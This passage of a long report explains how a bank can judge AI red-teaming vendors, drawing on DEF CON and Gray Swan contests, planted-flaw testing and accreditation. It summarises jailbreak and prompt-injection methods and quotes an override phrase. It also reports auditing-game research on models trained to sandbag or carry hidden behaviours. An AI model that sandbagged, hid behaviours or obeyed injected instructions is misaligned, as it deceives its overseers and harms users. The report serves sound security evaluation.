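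Testing in specialist fields requires people who can judge the answers. A doctor can tell whether a chatbot's advice on a dose is dangerous, and a biologist can tell whether its laboratory instructions would work. Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions for earlier exercises and found that some required highly specialised degrees, while others required only experience in red teaming or in a relevant field. The DEF CON winner concluded that testing legal advice requires a panel of lawyers.

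One person rarely has all these skills, so the bank should judge the team as a whole. For its chatbot, it might ask for a tester with experience of AI agents, a conventional penetration tester and a fraud investigator. If it adds Spanish to the test, it also needs someone who speaks Spanish well enough to notice a subtly wrong answer about a disputed payment.

### A short paid trial

The most direct way to judge testers is to watch them work. The bank could pay the named testers from each of its two or three preferred vendors for a day's work on a copy of the chatbot, then reproduce their findings and read their reports. Unlike a certificate, a trial covers the bank's own kind of system, and a weak tester cannot pass it by memorising definitions. The bank can also see how testers work, including whether they rely too heavily on automated tools without checking the results, as the weaker professionals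 did in the university study.

In that study, Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000, which suggests what a trial might cost. The results of a trial could also mislead the bank. The overall winner had studied the network from outside before getting access to the test machine, which gave him or her a head start, so the bank should give all testers the same information at the same time. Most flaws were each found by only one or two people, so the bank should not reject a tester for missing a particular flaw that another found.

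A single day is also a small sample. Suppose a strong tester makes four valid findings a day on average and a weak one makes two, at random times. The weak tester would match or beat the strong one on 27% of days. Over two days each, the chance of this falls to about 15%. The bank should use the trial alongside other evidence, and consider the quality of the findings as well as their number.

Certificates and contest records are easier to check than a trial is to run, so a buyer can use them to choose which testers to invite to a trial. After that, a good trial result should usually count for more than another certificate.

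### Would this shut out self-taught testers?

Requiring a particular certificate could exclude capable people who learned on their own. OffSec's *AI-300*, the course and exam for its AI certificate, starts at $1,749. EC-Council requires either two years of work in information security or attendance at its official training, plus a $100 application fee. A talented student might have neither the money nor the work experience. These barriers also make a certificate less informative, because strong and weak testers face the same fees, and holding the certificate partly reflects wealth and employment history.

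The bank can avoid most of this problem by accepting several kinds of evidence. A self-taught tester might offer credited vulnerability reports, good results in several open contests, or a well-documented attack on a free practice system. The bank should pay for the trial, since an unpaid one would favour people and firms that can afford to work for nothing.

Buyers should still require an identity check for anyone who will see customer data, however good their contest record under a pseudonym. If the job calls for medical or biological judgement, the team also needs someone with that training, because a self-taught jailbreaker may get a model to give dangerous advice without realising that it is dangerous.

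## How much of a crowdsourced test is noise or duplication?

A bank that cannot tell which testers are best could invite several hundred at once. It would usually pay them for what they find instead of for their time. The bank gets a wider range of attackers than a small team would provide, but someone has to read everything the testers submit.

### From invitation to payment

The bank, or a vendor acting for it, first publishes which copy of the chatbot to attack, which harms count and which methods are off limits. Testers attack the chatbot and submit the attempts they think succeeded. Screeners then check and label each submission.

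- A valid submission shows a real weakness within the scope, with enough evidence to confirm it.
- An invalid one describes a failure that did not happen, did no harm or fell outside the scope.
- A duplicate is a valid submission about a weakness that someone has already reported.

The screeners group duplicate reports, and the bank pays according to a published rule, such as a fixed sum for the first person to report each flaw.

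Suppose the crowd sends in 1,000 submissions, and the 300 valid ones describe 60 distinct flaws. Then 70% of the submissions are noise, and 80% of the valid ones are duplicates. Screening all 1,000 at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about four hours per distinct flaw. If a screener costs $80 an hour, the bank spends about $333 on screening per distinct flaw before it pays any rewards.

A quick first look at each submission can reduce the work. If two minutes per submission is enough to throw out 500 of the 700 invalid ones, the total falls to about 158 hours. But a hurried screener will also throw out some valid submissions. If that happens to one in 20, a flaw that only one person reported has a 5% chance of being lost, while one that five people reported will almost certainly survive.

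If a crowdsourcing vendor does the screening itself and sends the bank only the results, the bank should ask for all three numbers, because "300 valid findings" and "60 flaws" could describe the same test.

### When are two attacks the same?

In ordinary software, two reports are usually duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, and one repair fixes both. A weakness in a language model can rarely be traced to a specific line of code, and hundreds of differently worded prompts can exploit it.

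*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of duplication from the 2024 DEF CON contest. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate filter called WildGuard. While processing submissions, the judges discovered that the filter sent harmful requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking them outright. This made jailbreaks easier. Many of the submissions directly or indirectly reflected this one design choice, but a screener who compared only the prompts would have seen many different attacks.

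Software can easily remove exact copies, as Dziemian and colleagues did in their study of a prompt injection contest, using a short digital fingerprint of each text. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so the 8,648 successes that remained included many close variants. The researchers also sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, such as faking the model's own reasoning or promising it rewards. They noted that some participants might have used one strategy repeatedly, but could not say how to remove such repetition, so they left it in. Neither 8,648 nor 27 is the number of weaknesses developers would have to repair.

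The bank can group submissions by the missing check they exploit, then test the grouping by adding that check and replaying every submission in the group. Any that still work probably belong to another flaw. But testers will not want to wait for the repair before being paid, so the first grouping has to be provisional and open to appeal. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the organisers' invitation to the 2024 exercise, promised that independent experts would settle disputes.

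One failed rerun is also a poor reason to call a submission invalid. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of winning attacks on the same models, many failed.

### Four public exercises

The table shows how many attempts and submissions it took to produce the successes in four large exercises. The 2023 figures come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and the 2024 figures from McGregor and colleagues. Gray Swan ran the other two exercises. Zou and colleagues cover the first in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and Dziemian and colleagues studied the second.

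| | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, later contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Targets | 8 models, 21 challenges | 1 model with a filter | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | Not given | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Submitted for judging | 6,384 | 200 | Not given | 67,634 |
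| Judged successful | 2,702 | Not given | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In 2023, judges accepted 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%, which does not match the counts in the same slides). In the later Gray Swan contest, the share was only 13%, even though participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit. The share was lower partly because attacks usually had to stay hidden from the user to count.

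None of the totals in the last row is a count of distinct weaknesses. In 2023 there were at most 168 combinations of a challenge and a model, so even if participants beat every combination, they beat each one 16 times on average. The same calculation for the spring 2025 contest gives at least 64 successes per combination. One of the 2023 challenges asked participants to replicate a known prompt injection.

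### From one bad answer to a pattern

The 2023 exercise rewarded single bad answers, and participants often repeated themselves while looking for them. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that 9.8% of the 2,413 prompts beginning "You are a" succeeded. All 580 attempts that told the chatbot to "ignore the previous instruction" failed. The first hundred of those failures were useful evidence, but the rest added little. Effort was also uneven, with 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 191 about whether a model treated minority groups inconsistently.

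A buyer also could not use the results to judge a particular product. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some of the eight targets were research models with little safety training, and others had extra layers of protection.

For 2024, the organisers asked for statistical evidence. They argued that a model that sometimes errs will always produce a few bad answers, so a developer can dismiss any single example as chance. Participants therefore had to use a set of prompts to show a tendency missing from OLMo's model card, the model's public documentation. AI Village's *Rubric*, the scoring guide, assessed whether the report showed a violation of the model card, whether a published evaluation already covered the case, and whether the evidence was sound. It also said the organisers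 were worried about "being swamped with submissions".

The higher standard probably helped with that. Participants sent in 0.4 reports each, down from 2.8 submissions the year before. But each report took longer to judge, and McGregor and colleagues compare the work to peer review. They still sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the reporter had shown one instance of a known kind of failure. CSET (2024) reported that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend, reading every report by hand.

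Screening capacity also limited what the crowd could test. The prizewinner who wrote for CSET first got past the filter by switching between Japanese, computer code and Korean, and later turned to legal advice. The judges had trouble grading replies in foreign languages, so they required submissions in English on the second day. A bank that invites Spanish-speaking testers also needs Spanish-speaking screeners, or it will lose the coverage it paid for.

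A clear written standard matters as much as the number of screeners. Sven Cattell, who led both DEF CON exercises, writes in DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* that the public cannot properly red-team an AI model while the documents describing its purpose remain fragmented and inadequate. That seems too strong, since he also says that participants at his own event wrote better tests for some security topics than the existing ones. But if the bank has never decided whether its chatbot may discuss a payment that another customer made to the caller, its screeners cannot judge whether a report of the chatbot doing so is valid.

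### One attack, many models

A crowd can also multiply its successes by reusing an attack on other targets. Zou and colleagues found a template with a blank for any harmful task. With one message, it broke 58% of the 44 scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and a third of them on Llama 3.3 70B. A participant could have collected about 25 successes on Gemini alone by changing a few words of the template.

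CAISI, which is part of NIST, helped to analyse the data from the later contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. In the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. CAISI suggests that some widely reusable attacks exploit a weakness in the way many models follow instructions. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next during the contest, which may have inflated these rates.

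If the bank lets a crowd attack its chatbot on several models, it should count an attack that works on all of them as one attack and note the most robust model it worked on. The bank has another reason to replay old attacks, including failed ones, before moving the chatbot to a cheaper model.

### What the bank pays for, it gets more of

Paying for every success encourages people to repeat whatever works. During the 2024 exercise, the judges introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. McGregor and colleagues write that this "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. *GRT2 review*, Farley's log of his participation, shows the effect of the change. He went on to run 20 different prompts 25 times each before submitting his report.

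The small payments did help one security engineer, who started with single jailbreaks, learned to document systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 rewards. They recommend keeping some recognition for single examples, with a limit.

A bank that pays only the first person to report a flaw spends less on duplicate reports. But testers may then rush to submit reports without good evidence, or may not report an obvious flaw because they assume somebody else already has. Paying more for severe flaws encourages testers to look for ways to steal money rather than ways to provoke rude replies, but it also tempts them to exaggerate. LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes a complaint that "every report is labeled critical" in its coverage of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The bank's own staff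 should therefore set the severity.

The spring 2025 contest gave prizes for total successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. The bank could similarly pay the full reward to the first person to report a flaw and a token sum to the next few who find it independently.

### Reports written by AI

AI has made plausible reports cheap to write. Suppose a report costs ten cents to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $50. The sender makes an average of 40 cents per report, while the bank spends 25 hours screening reports for each one that earns the reward. Adding 1,000 invalid submissions to the 1,000 in the invented example would double the bank's screening time to 500 hours, and the bank would learn nothing more.

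Most of the evidence comes from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in ordinary software. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first required reporters to declare any use of AI. According to LWN, the rule worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

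Larger companies have made changes too:

- GitHub divided its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes.
- Apple limited how many reports each researcher may submit, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs*, which cites the Financial Times.
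- Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty on October 1. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google had already warned in March about reports of imaginary bugs, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

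But AI-written reports are not always junk, and the ones sent to curl quickly improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post about the project, says that worthless reports had stopped being a problem. Nearly all the reports now involved AI, but about 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. Ending the payments may have driven away the worst senders, but better AI tools could also explain the improvement. Volume then became the problem. In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024 and were long, detailed and credible.

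Many of these reports had some value even though they were not valid. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the project reviewed 45 findings from an AI scan, confirming five as vulnerabilities and classing 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A bank's screeners would need a similar middle category for problems such as a chatbot misquoting a fee in a way that doesn't help an attacker.

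Invented findings should be less of a problem when testers must attack the chatbot on the programme's own platform. In the 2024 DEF CON exercise, the platform recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found reports whose claims did not match their own data. McGregor and colleagues suggest screening people by their past results, as the bounty company Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. That would save time, but a strict filter can also keep out talented newcomers. The top earner in 2024, for example, had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

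### What duplicates can tell the bank

Duplicates take time to screen, but they also show how easy a flaw is to find. If 40 of 200 testers independently got the chatbot to change a stranger's phone number, a thief would probably soon manage it too. If only one tester did, the flaw is probably harder to find. When two flaws would do similar damage, the bank should usually first repair the one that more testers found. Overlap between testers also helps estimate how many flaws they all missed.

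To judge whether others would think of the same trick, the bank has to count people, not submissions. All 63 attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' largest group of near-identical attacks came from one person. Another group had only 19 attacks, but they came from nine people, which is much better evidence that others would think of it too. Even then, the nine may have learned the technique from the same public source.

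The number of reports of a flaw also depends on how many people looked for it. A flaw that five of ten testers found is easier to find than one that ten of 200 found, even though the second has twice as many reports. The bank should ask how many people tried each attack goal as well as how many succeeded, and it should tell screeners to keep duplicate reports after deciding whom to pay.

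## Can vendors be tested with planted flaws?

Even with several hundred testers, the bank cannot know how many flaws they all missed. To better judge a vendor's work, it can put known weaknesses, called *planted flaws*, into a copy of its chatbot, let the vendor test the copy, and count how many of them appear in the report. The share of planted flaws that the vendor finds is its *detection rate*.

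### The arithmetic of error seeding

Software engineers call this method error seeding. *Software Quality* credits it to Harlan Mills, who wrote a technical report on it at IBM in 1972. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of the natural faults as of the planted ones, then

estimated natural flaws = natural flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found.

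Suppose the bank plants 10 flaws, and the vendor finds 6 of them along with 18 natural ones. The estimate is 18 × 10 / 6 = 30 natural flaws, so the vendor has missed about 12. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) gives a larger example, in which a team finds 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 natural ones. That implies nearly 970 natural defects, more than a third of them still undiscovered.

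The bank's estimate is much less certain than the larger one. The vendor found 6 of the 10 planted flaws, so the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The chatbot could therefore have anywhere from 21 to 69 natural flaws, and the vendor could have missed between 3 and 51 of them. The estimate would also have been 36 if the vendor had found five planted flaws, and 26 if it had found seven. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, calls this effect of a single planted flaw "integer error".

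Ten planted flaws are also too few to rank vendors reliably. If one vendor finds 80% of such flaws on average and another finds 60%, the weaker vendor will match or beat the stronger one in about 22% of trials. With 40 planted flaws, that happens only about 3% of the time. Both figures assume that finding one planted flaw does not make the next easier to find.

As with overlap estimates from two teams, uneven difficulty can make this estimate too low. A larger trial does not help if the planted flaws are easier to find than the natural ones. Suppose a vendor finds 90% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones, and the chatbot has 20 natural flaws of each kind. The vendor will find about 18 easy flaws and 2 hard ones. If the bank planted only easy flaws, it would see a detection rate of 90%, estimate that the chatbot had about 22 natural flaws, and conclude that the vendor had missed two flaws rather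 than the actual 20.

The Air Force report's remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and estimate each level separately. If the bank planted ten easy and ten hard flaws, the vendor would typically find nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones. Both estimates would then be about 20. The estimate for hard flaws would be very rough, though, because it would depend on a single discovery.

### Planted flaws for the bank's chatbot

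The planted flaws should cover different parts of the system and require different skills to find. The table gives four examples, each with a clean counterpart, a similar component that works properly. The bank uses these counterparts to catch false findings.

| Planted flaw | What the bank changes in the copy | Proof that the vendor found it | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret | The chatbot's instructions contain an invented staff code | The code appears in a reply | A second code, which separate software removes from every reply |
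| An over-permitted tool | The transaction tool accepts any account number | The log shows a stranger reading a fictional customer's transactions | The card-freezing tool, which checks the login itself |
| A rule that fails in one language | The identity check for a new phone number does not work in Spanish | The number changes in the database after a Spanish conversation | The same check in Tagalog, where it works |
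| A weakness after many turns | The chatbot loses its rule on suspicious transfers after 15 messages | A forbidden transfer goes through late in a conversation | The rule on freezing cards, which stays in force |

A vendor that sends only single messages in English could find the first two flaws but not the others. If the bank tells the vendor to test only in English, the bank should leave out the Spanish flaw, because it would be the bank's fault if the vendor missed it.

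The bank's staff should attack each planted flaw themselves before the test and record how often the attack works. Otherwise the vendor might lose points for missing a flaw that does not exist. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* recommends planting defects of every severity across all the product's functions. It also warns that teams forget to remove planted defects or introduce new errors while removing them. The bank can avoid both problems by planting flaws only in a copy of the system with fictional customers and deleting the copy afterwards.

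Without clean counterparts, a vendor could get a perfect detection rate by reporting everything as broken. False alarms can be common even when an auditor is trying to be accurate. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, a 2026 study, had an AI auditor judge whether models had hidden quirks, such as secretly promoting animal welfare. The auditor correctly concluded that an unaltered Llama model had no hidden quirk only 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is no longer a leading model, but a buyer would need clean cases to learn whether a newer one does better.

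The copy must not reveal which parts the bank has altered, as a file named "planted_flaw_3" or an unusual error message would. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this in a test where an AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models by sending them queries. Before the test, the researchers checked that the flawed and clean versions of all 32 models answered in the same format. They also kept every query, used a program to flag attempts to look inside the models, and read each flagged query. A bank could do the same with an automated platform's logs.

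### How the card industry tests its scanners

The payment-card industry has used planted flaws to approve vendors for years. Under its rules, an online shop must pass a security scan by an approved vendor every three months. According to *Become an ASV*, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the industry's security standards, tests applicants on a network it built to resemble a typical customer's. The Council deliberately added vulnerabilities and faulty settings to that network.

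The test also covers the work before and after the scan. A Council representative plays a client on the phone to see whether the vendor can work out what it needs to scan. The vendor then scans the network on an agreed date and submits a summary and a detailed report, and the two sides talk again. The Council evaluates the findings and the reports. Approved vendors must retake the test every year. A vendor that fails learns where it fell short and can pay to retake it, but after three failures the Council may make it wait or bar it from further attempts.

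The Council says on its page *Approved Scanning Vendors* that approval indicates only that a vendor has met its requirements for this kind of scanning. An independent test suggests that buyers should heed this caution. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They then ordered scans from six services, as ordinary customers would.

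| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 |

One unapproved service found as many flaws as one of the approved ones. Price was not a reliable guide either. Scanners 1 and 4 ran on the same infrastructure, but one cost six times as much as the other. No service found either of the two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database. The researchers then repaired only what each service told them to repair, and all six services certified the shop while it still had between 7 and 25 of the flaws.

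This is partly because these scanners must not disturb live websites, which makes some flaws hard to detect. The independent test also used different flaws from the Council's, so it does not show that the approved vendors had just learned to pass the official test. But the Council told the researchers that preventing such gaming was a priority and that it kept changing its test to do so. Rahaman and colleagues also note that a lenient scanner may earn more than a strict one, because customers want to pass. Buyers of red teaming who reward clean reports give vendors the same incentive to be lenient.

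The researchers could not name the services because some of them forbid customers to publish test results. A bank that wants to plant flaws should check that its contract allows it to do so and to share the results with other buyers.

### Announced tests and blind tests

Laboratories have a similar practice called proficiency testing. *Proficiency Testing* describes how an organiser sends samples from the same source to several laboratories and analyses their results statistically. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets general competence requirements for the organisations that run these tests. *GITAD 2020* describes a scheme for forensic genetics laboratories that grew from 8 participants to 58 in 20 years. Participation was free, and some DNA databases accepted it as proof that a laboratory was fit to contribute data.

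A proficiency test for red-teaming vendors would give each vendor an identical copy of a chatbot with planted flaws. An organisation that accredits testers could run the test. A search of research papers found no public test of this kind, although one may exist elsewhere. One obstacle is that the field has not agreed on criteria for assessing red-teaming, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes. An organiser would have to decide, for example, whether a vendor that extracts half of a secret code has found the flaw.

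Most proficiency tests are open, meaning participants know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may inflate measured accuracy, because people may behave differently during a test and the tests are often too easy. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 American study that sent laboratories both open and blind samples. The laboratories missed more and raised more false alarms on the blind samples.

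Hundl and colleagues describe a blind testing programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center. Quality staff invented suspects, prepared evidence such as blood samples and drugs, and submitted it through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily. The standard was sometimes modest, since a case in which the analyst developed no fingerprints from an object still passed if the analyst had followed the correct procedure. The laboratory was also testing itself, so the perfect score is less convincing than one from an outside organiser.

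The practical lessons are more useful to the bank than the score. Analysts recognised 51 cases as tests, sometimes because the police officer's handwriting was too neat or the fingerprints were too good. One examiner noticed that a gun came from the laboratory's own collection. The quality staff responded by writing with the wrong hand and using real evidence the police were about to destroy. They also gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identified a test, and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. The bank could ask vendors afterwards which flaws looked artificial, and pay for useful answers.

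When a result differed from the expected one, the staff had made a mistake in preparing the sample. In one case, the quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, which the analyst correctly reported. The bank should therefore investigate an unexpected finding in a clean component before calling it false. The bank may have made a mistake while preparing the copy, or the vendor may have found a natural flaw.

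Blind tests also exposed problems outside the analysis. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added another check. In red teaming, a blind test could reveal that a tester had found a flaw but an editor had dropped it from the report.

An announced test mostly shows what a vendor can do when it assigns its best people. To learn what ordinary clients get, the organiser of a proficiency test would have to pose as one of them, as Rahaman and colleagues did. More simply, a single bank can state in the contract that the copy may contain planted flaws, without disclosing whether it does or where they are.

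Blind tests take staff time, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time employees. Planted flaws also use the vendor's time. If the vendor spends 15 of its 100 hours finding and documenting them, the bank gets 15 fewer hours of work on natural flaws. Houston aimed to keep blind cases to about 5% of each section's work for a similar reason. A bank could plant only a few flaws in each engagement and combine the results over several years, provided the same people do the testing.

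### Auditing games

AI researchers have used planted flaws to test people who examine models. In an *auditing game*, one team builds a set of models, some of which have a hidden property, and another team tries to work out which ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game played by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. The hidden property was sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than the model can.

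The builders made five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. Some of the harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The auditors, a team of three or four people, did not know which models sandbagged or how the builders had made them. They had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models further. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one, with understandable evidence for each accusation.

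After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones, which was the only model they recommended for use. After the second phase, they had two right. They found the sandbagging model they had missed and stopped accusing one of the harmless ones, but they became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which they had identified correctly. Random guessing would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average.

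This was a hard test, because the builders were trying to defeat the auditors, and flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. The auditors also ran out of time to try further training, their most effective method, on every model. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The three false accusations are still a good reason to include clean cases. If all five models had been sandbagging, the same verdicts would have scored four out of five in the first phase.

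Software can run many more of these tests than people can. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI auditor on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might well do better. The scoring ignored wrong guesses, but in a real engagement they would waste engineers' time.

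The choice of hidden behaviour could reverse the ranking of two methods. One of the additional tools gave the auditor transcripts of conversations in which another program had probed the model. The auditor detected hidden support for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with the transcripts. For models that deferred too much to users, it succeeded 41 times with the transcripts and 17 times with ordinary chat. If the bank plants mostly one kind of flaw, it may end up choosing the vendor that specialises in that kind.

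The training method mattered as well. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. Two flaws that look the same to a customer can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, depending on how they were planted.

These auditing games are only indirect evidence about commercial vendors. None of the auditors was a vendor working for a paying client, and they were looking for hidden tendencies in a model. A bank's vendor also looks for missing checks in the software around the model, so one that does poorly in an auditing game could still be good at stealing money through a chatbot. The bank can use the same design, but it has to test its own vendors to find out how good they are.

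### Planted flaws can be too easy

The most serious objection is that success on planted flaws may be weak evidence of success on real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested this on ordinary software, using eight fuzzers and more than 80 years of computing time. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Sixteen of the test programs came from a bug-finding competition. In those programs, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 planted bugs (85%) but none of the 50 documented real bugs.

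Error seeding would have failed completely here. The fuzzers found 85% of the planted bugs and none of the real ones, so the formula gives an estimate of zero real bugs. One likely reason is that the planted bugs were close to the main path the fuzzers took through each program and the real ones were further away. Planted bugs can also be too hard to find. In one program, the fuzzers found only 1 of 97, though the planting method used there can create bugs that are impossible to trigger.

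In a chatbot, a secret code in the instructions is easy to find, since almost every tester will ask for it. The bank also needs flaws that appear only when several conditions coincide, such as when a payment description contains certain text and the user then asks in Spanish about transactions. It can also restore real flaws that its engineers have repaired, or copy published ones, such as the payment-description flaw that Blue41 found at another bank. But Bundt and colleagues caution that known bugs may favour methods similar to those that first found them, so the bank should add some flaws devised by its own fraud staff.

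The bank can later check whether its planted flaws were realistic. Suppose the vendor found 80% of them, but a second team then finds 20 natural flaws, only five of which the vendor had reported. The planted flaws were probably too easy, and the next set should be harder. Until the bank has done this, a low detection rate is more informative than a high one. A high rate may only mean that the planted flaws were easy, but a vendor that misses easy flaws will probably miss harder natural ones too.

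### Leaks and preparation for the test

Planted flaws lose their value once vendors know what they are, which can happen when a tester changes employers or two vendors use the same freelancer. Rahaman and colleagues recommend adding new kinds of flaw and moving the old ones, because vendors can gradually learn a fixed test. For example, the bank could move the over-permission from the transaction tool to the card-freezing tool and change the language in which the identity check fails.

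The bank can also use clean counterparts to detect leaks. It could give one vendor a copy in which the identity check fails in Spanish, and another a copy in which it fails in Tagalog. If the second vendor reports the Spanish flaw, it has either made a mistake or heard about the first vendor's copy. Different copies make the scores harder to compare, so the bank should vary only a few flaws and compare vendors on the rest.

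Preparing for a test is not always cheating. If vendors start holding long conversations and hiring Spanish speakers because tests require it, their other clients will benefit too. Preparation does harm when a vendor memorises particular flaws, or learns to recognise planted ones and neglects the rest of the system. The bank can look for such neglect by comparing how much of the vendor's log covers the altered components with how much covers everything else.

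## What does accreditation of penetration testers show?

A bank that cannot run its own trial with planted flaws may look for an accredited vendor, one that an outside body has formally recognized as meeting a written standard. Conventional penetration testers have had accreditation for years, and firms that test AI systems have been able to apply for it since August 2026. The value of an accreditation depends on what the accreditor examined.

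### What an accreditor can inspect

A firm's procedures are the easiest thing for an accreditor to inspect. The accreditor can read the firm's written method, its rules for handling client data and its process for checking reports, and will see if the firm has no way of confirming its findings. But a firm with excellent written procedures can still assign the work to a tester who only pastes in old jailbreaks.

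An accreditor can also require the firm's staff to pass exams. Passing a practical exam is some evidence of a tester's skill, but it doesn't show how many hours they will spend on the bank's chatbot.

Past reports are more direct evidence of the service. An accreditor can tell from a report whether the vendor proved its findings, rated them sensibly and named the parts of the system that nobody tested. But the accreditor, like a client, usually can't tell what the vendor missed.

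An accreditor can learn what a firm misses only by scoring it on cases with known answers, as the payment-card industry does with its scanning vendors.

### CHECK

CHECK is a British government scheme for penetration testing firms, run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to the *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the NCSC assesses the testers' competence, the firm's use of a prescribed method, its commitment to improvement, and basic facts about its finances and security. The NCSC assesses firms when they join and randomly samples their work throughout the year, so firms must send it their reports on all systems classified below SECRET.

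Random sampling is more likely to catch poor work when the NCSC reads more reports. If a firm writes 40 reports a year and four are poor, the NCSC has a 36% chance of seeing at least one poor report if it reads four at random, and a 61% chance if it reads eight. Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* reports that the NCSC has increased the number and frequency of its reviews.

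NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team leaders to hold a professional security-testing title at "Principal" level and other testers to hold one at "Practitioner" level. A candidate for the Principal title must first obtain a team-leader qualification, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* (2025). Testers can't do CHECK work for two member firms at once. A similar rule in AI red teaming would make it harder for a shared freelancer to pass knowledge of planted flaws from one vendor to another.

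Several of CHECK's other rules would suit the bank's engagement. The firm and the client must agree on a realistic amount of time for the test. The report must name its author and list any restrictions the client imposed. If a client wants a test that won't help it understand its weaknesses, the firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. Under that rule, a vendor that thought an English-only test inappropriate would have had to say so in the report, where the bank's directors could have read it.

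Another rule would be much harder to apply to a chatbot. CHECK testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the scope, and the standard has annexes that illustrate what this means for infrastructure and for web applications. Penetration testers would mostly agree that they should obviously check for outdated components, but they might disagree about whether a chatbot test obviously includes talking to it in Tagalog or hiding instructions in a payment description. Anyone writing an annex for AI would have to settle such questions first.

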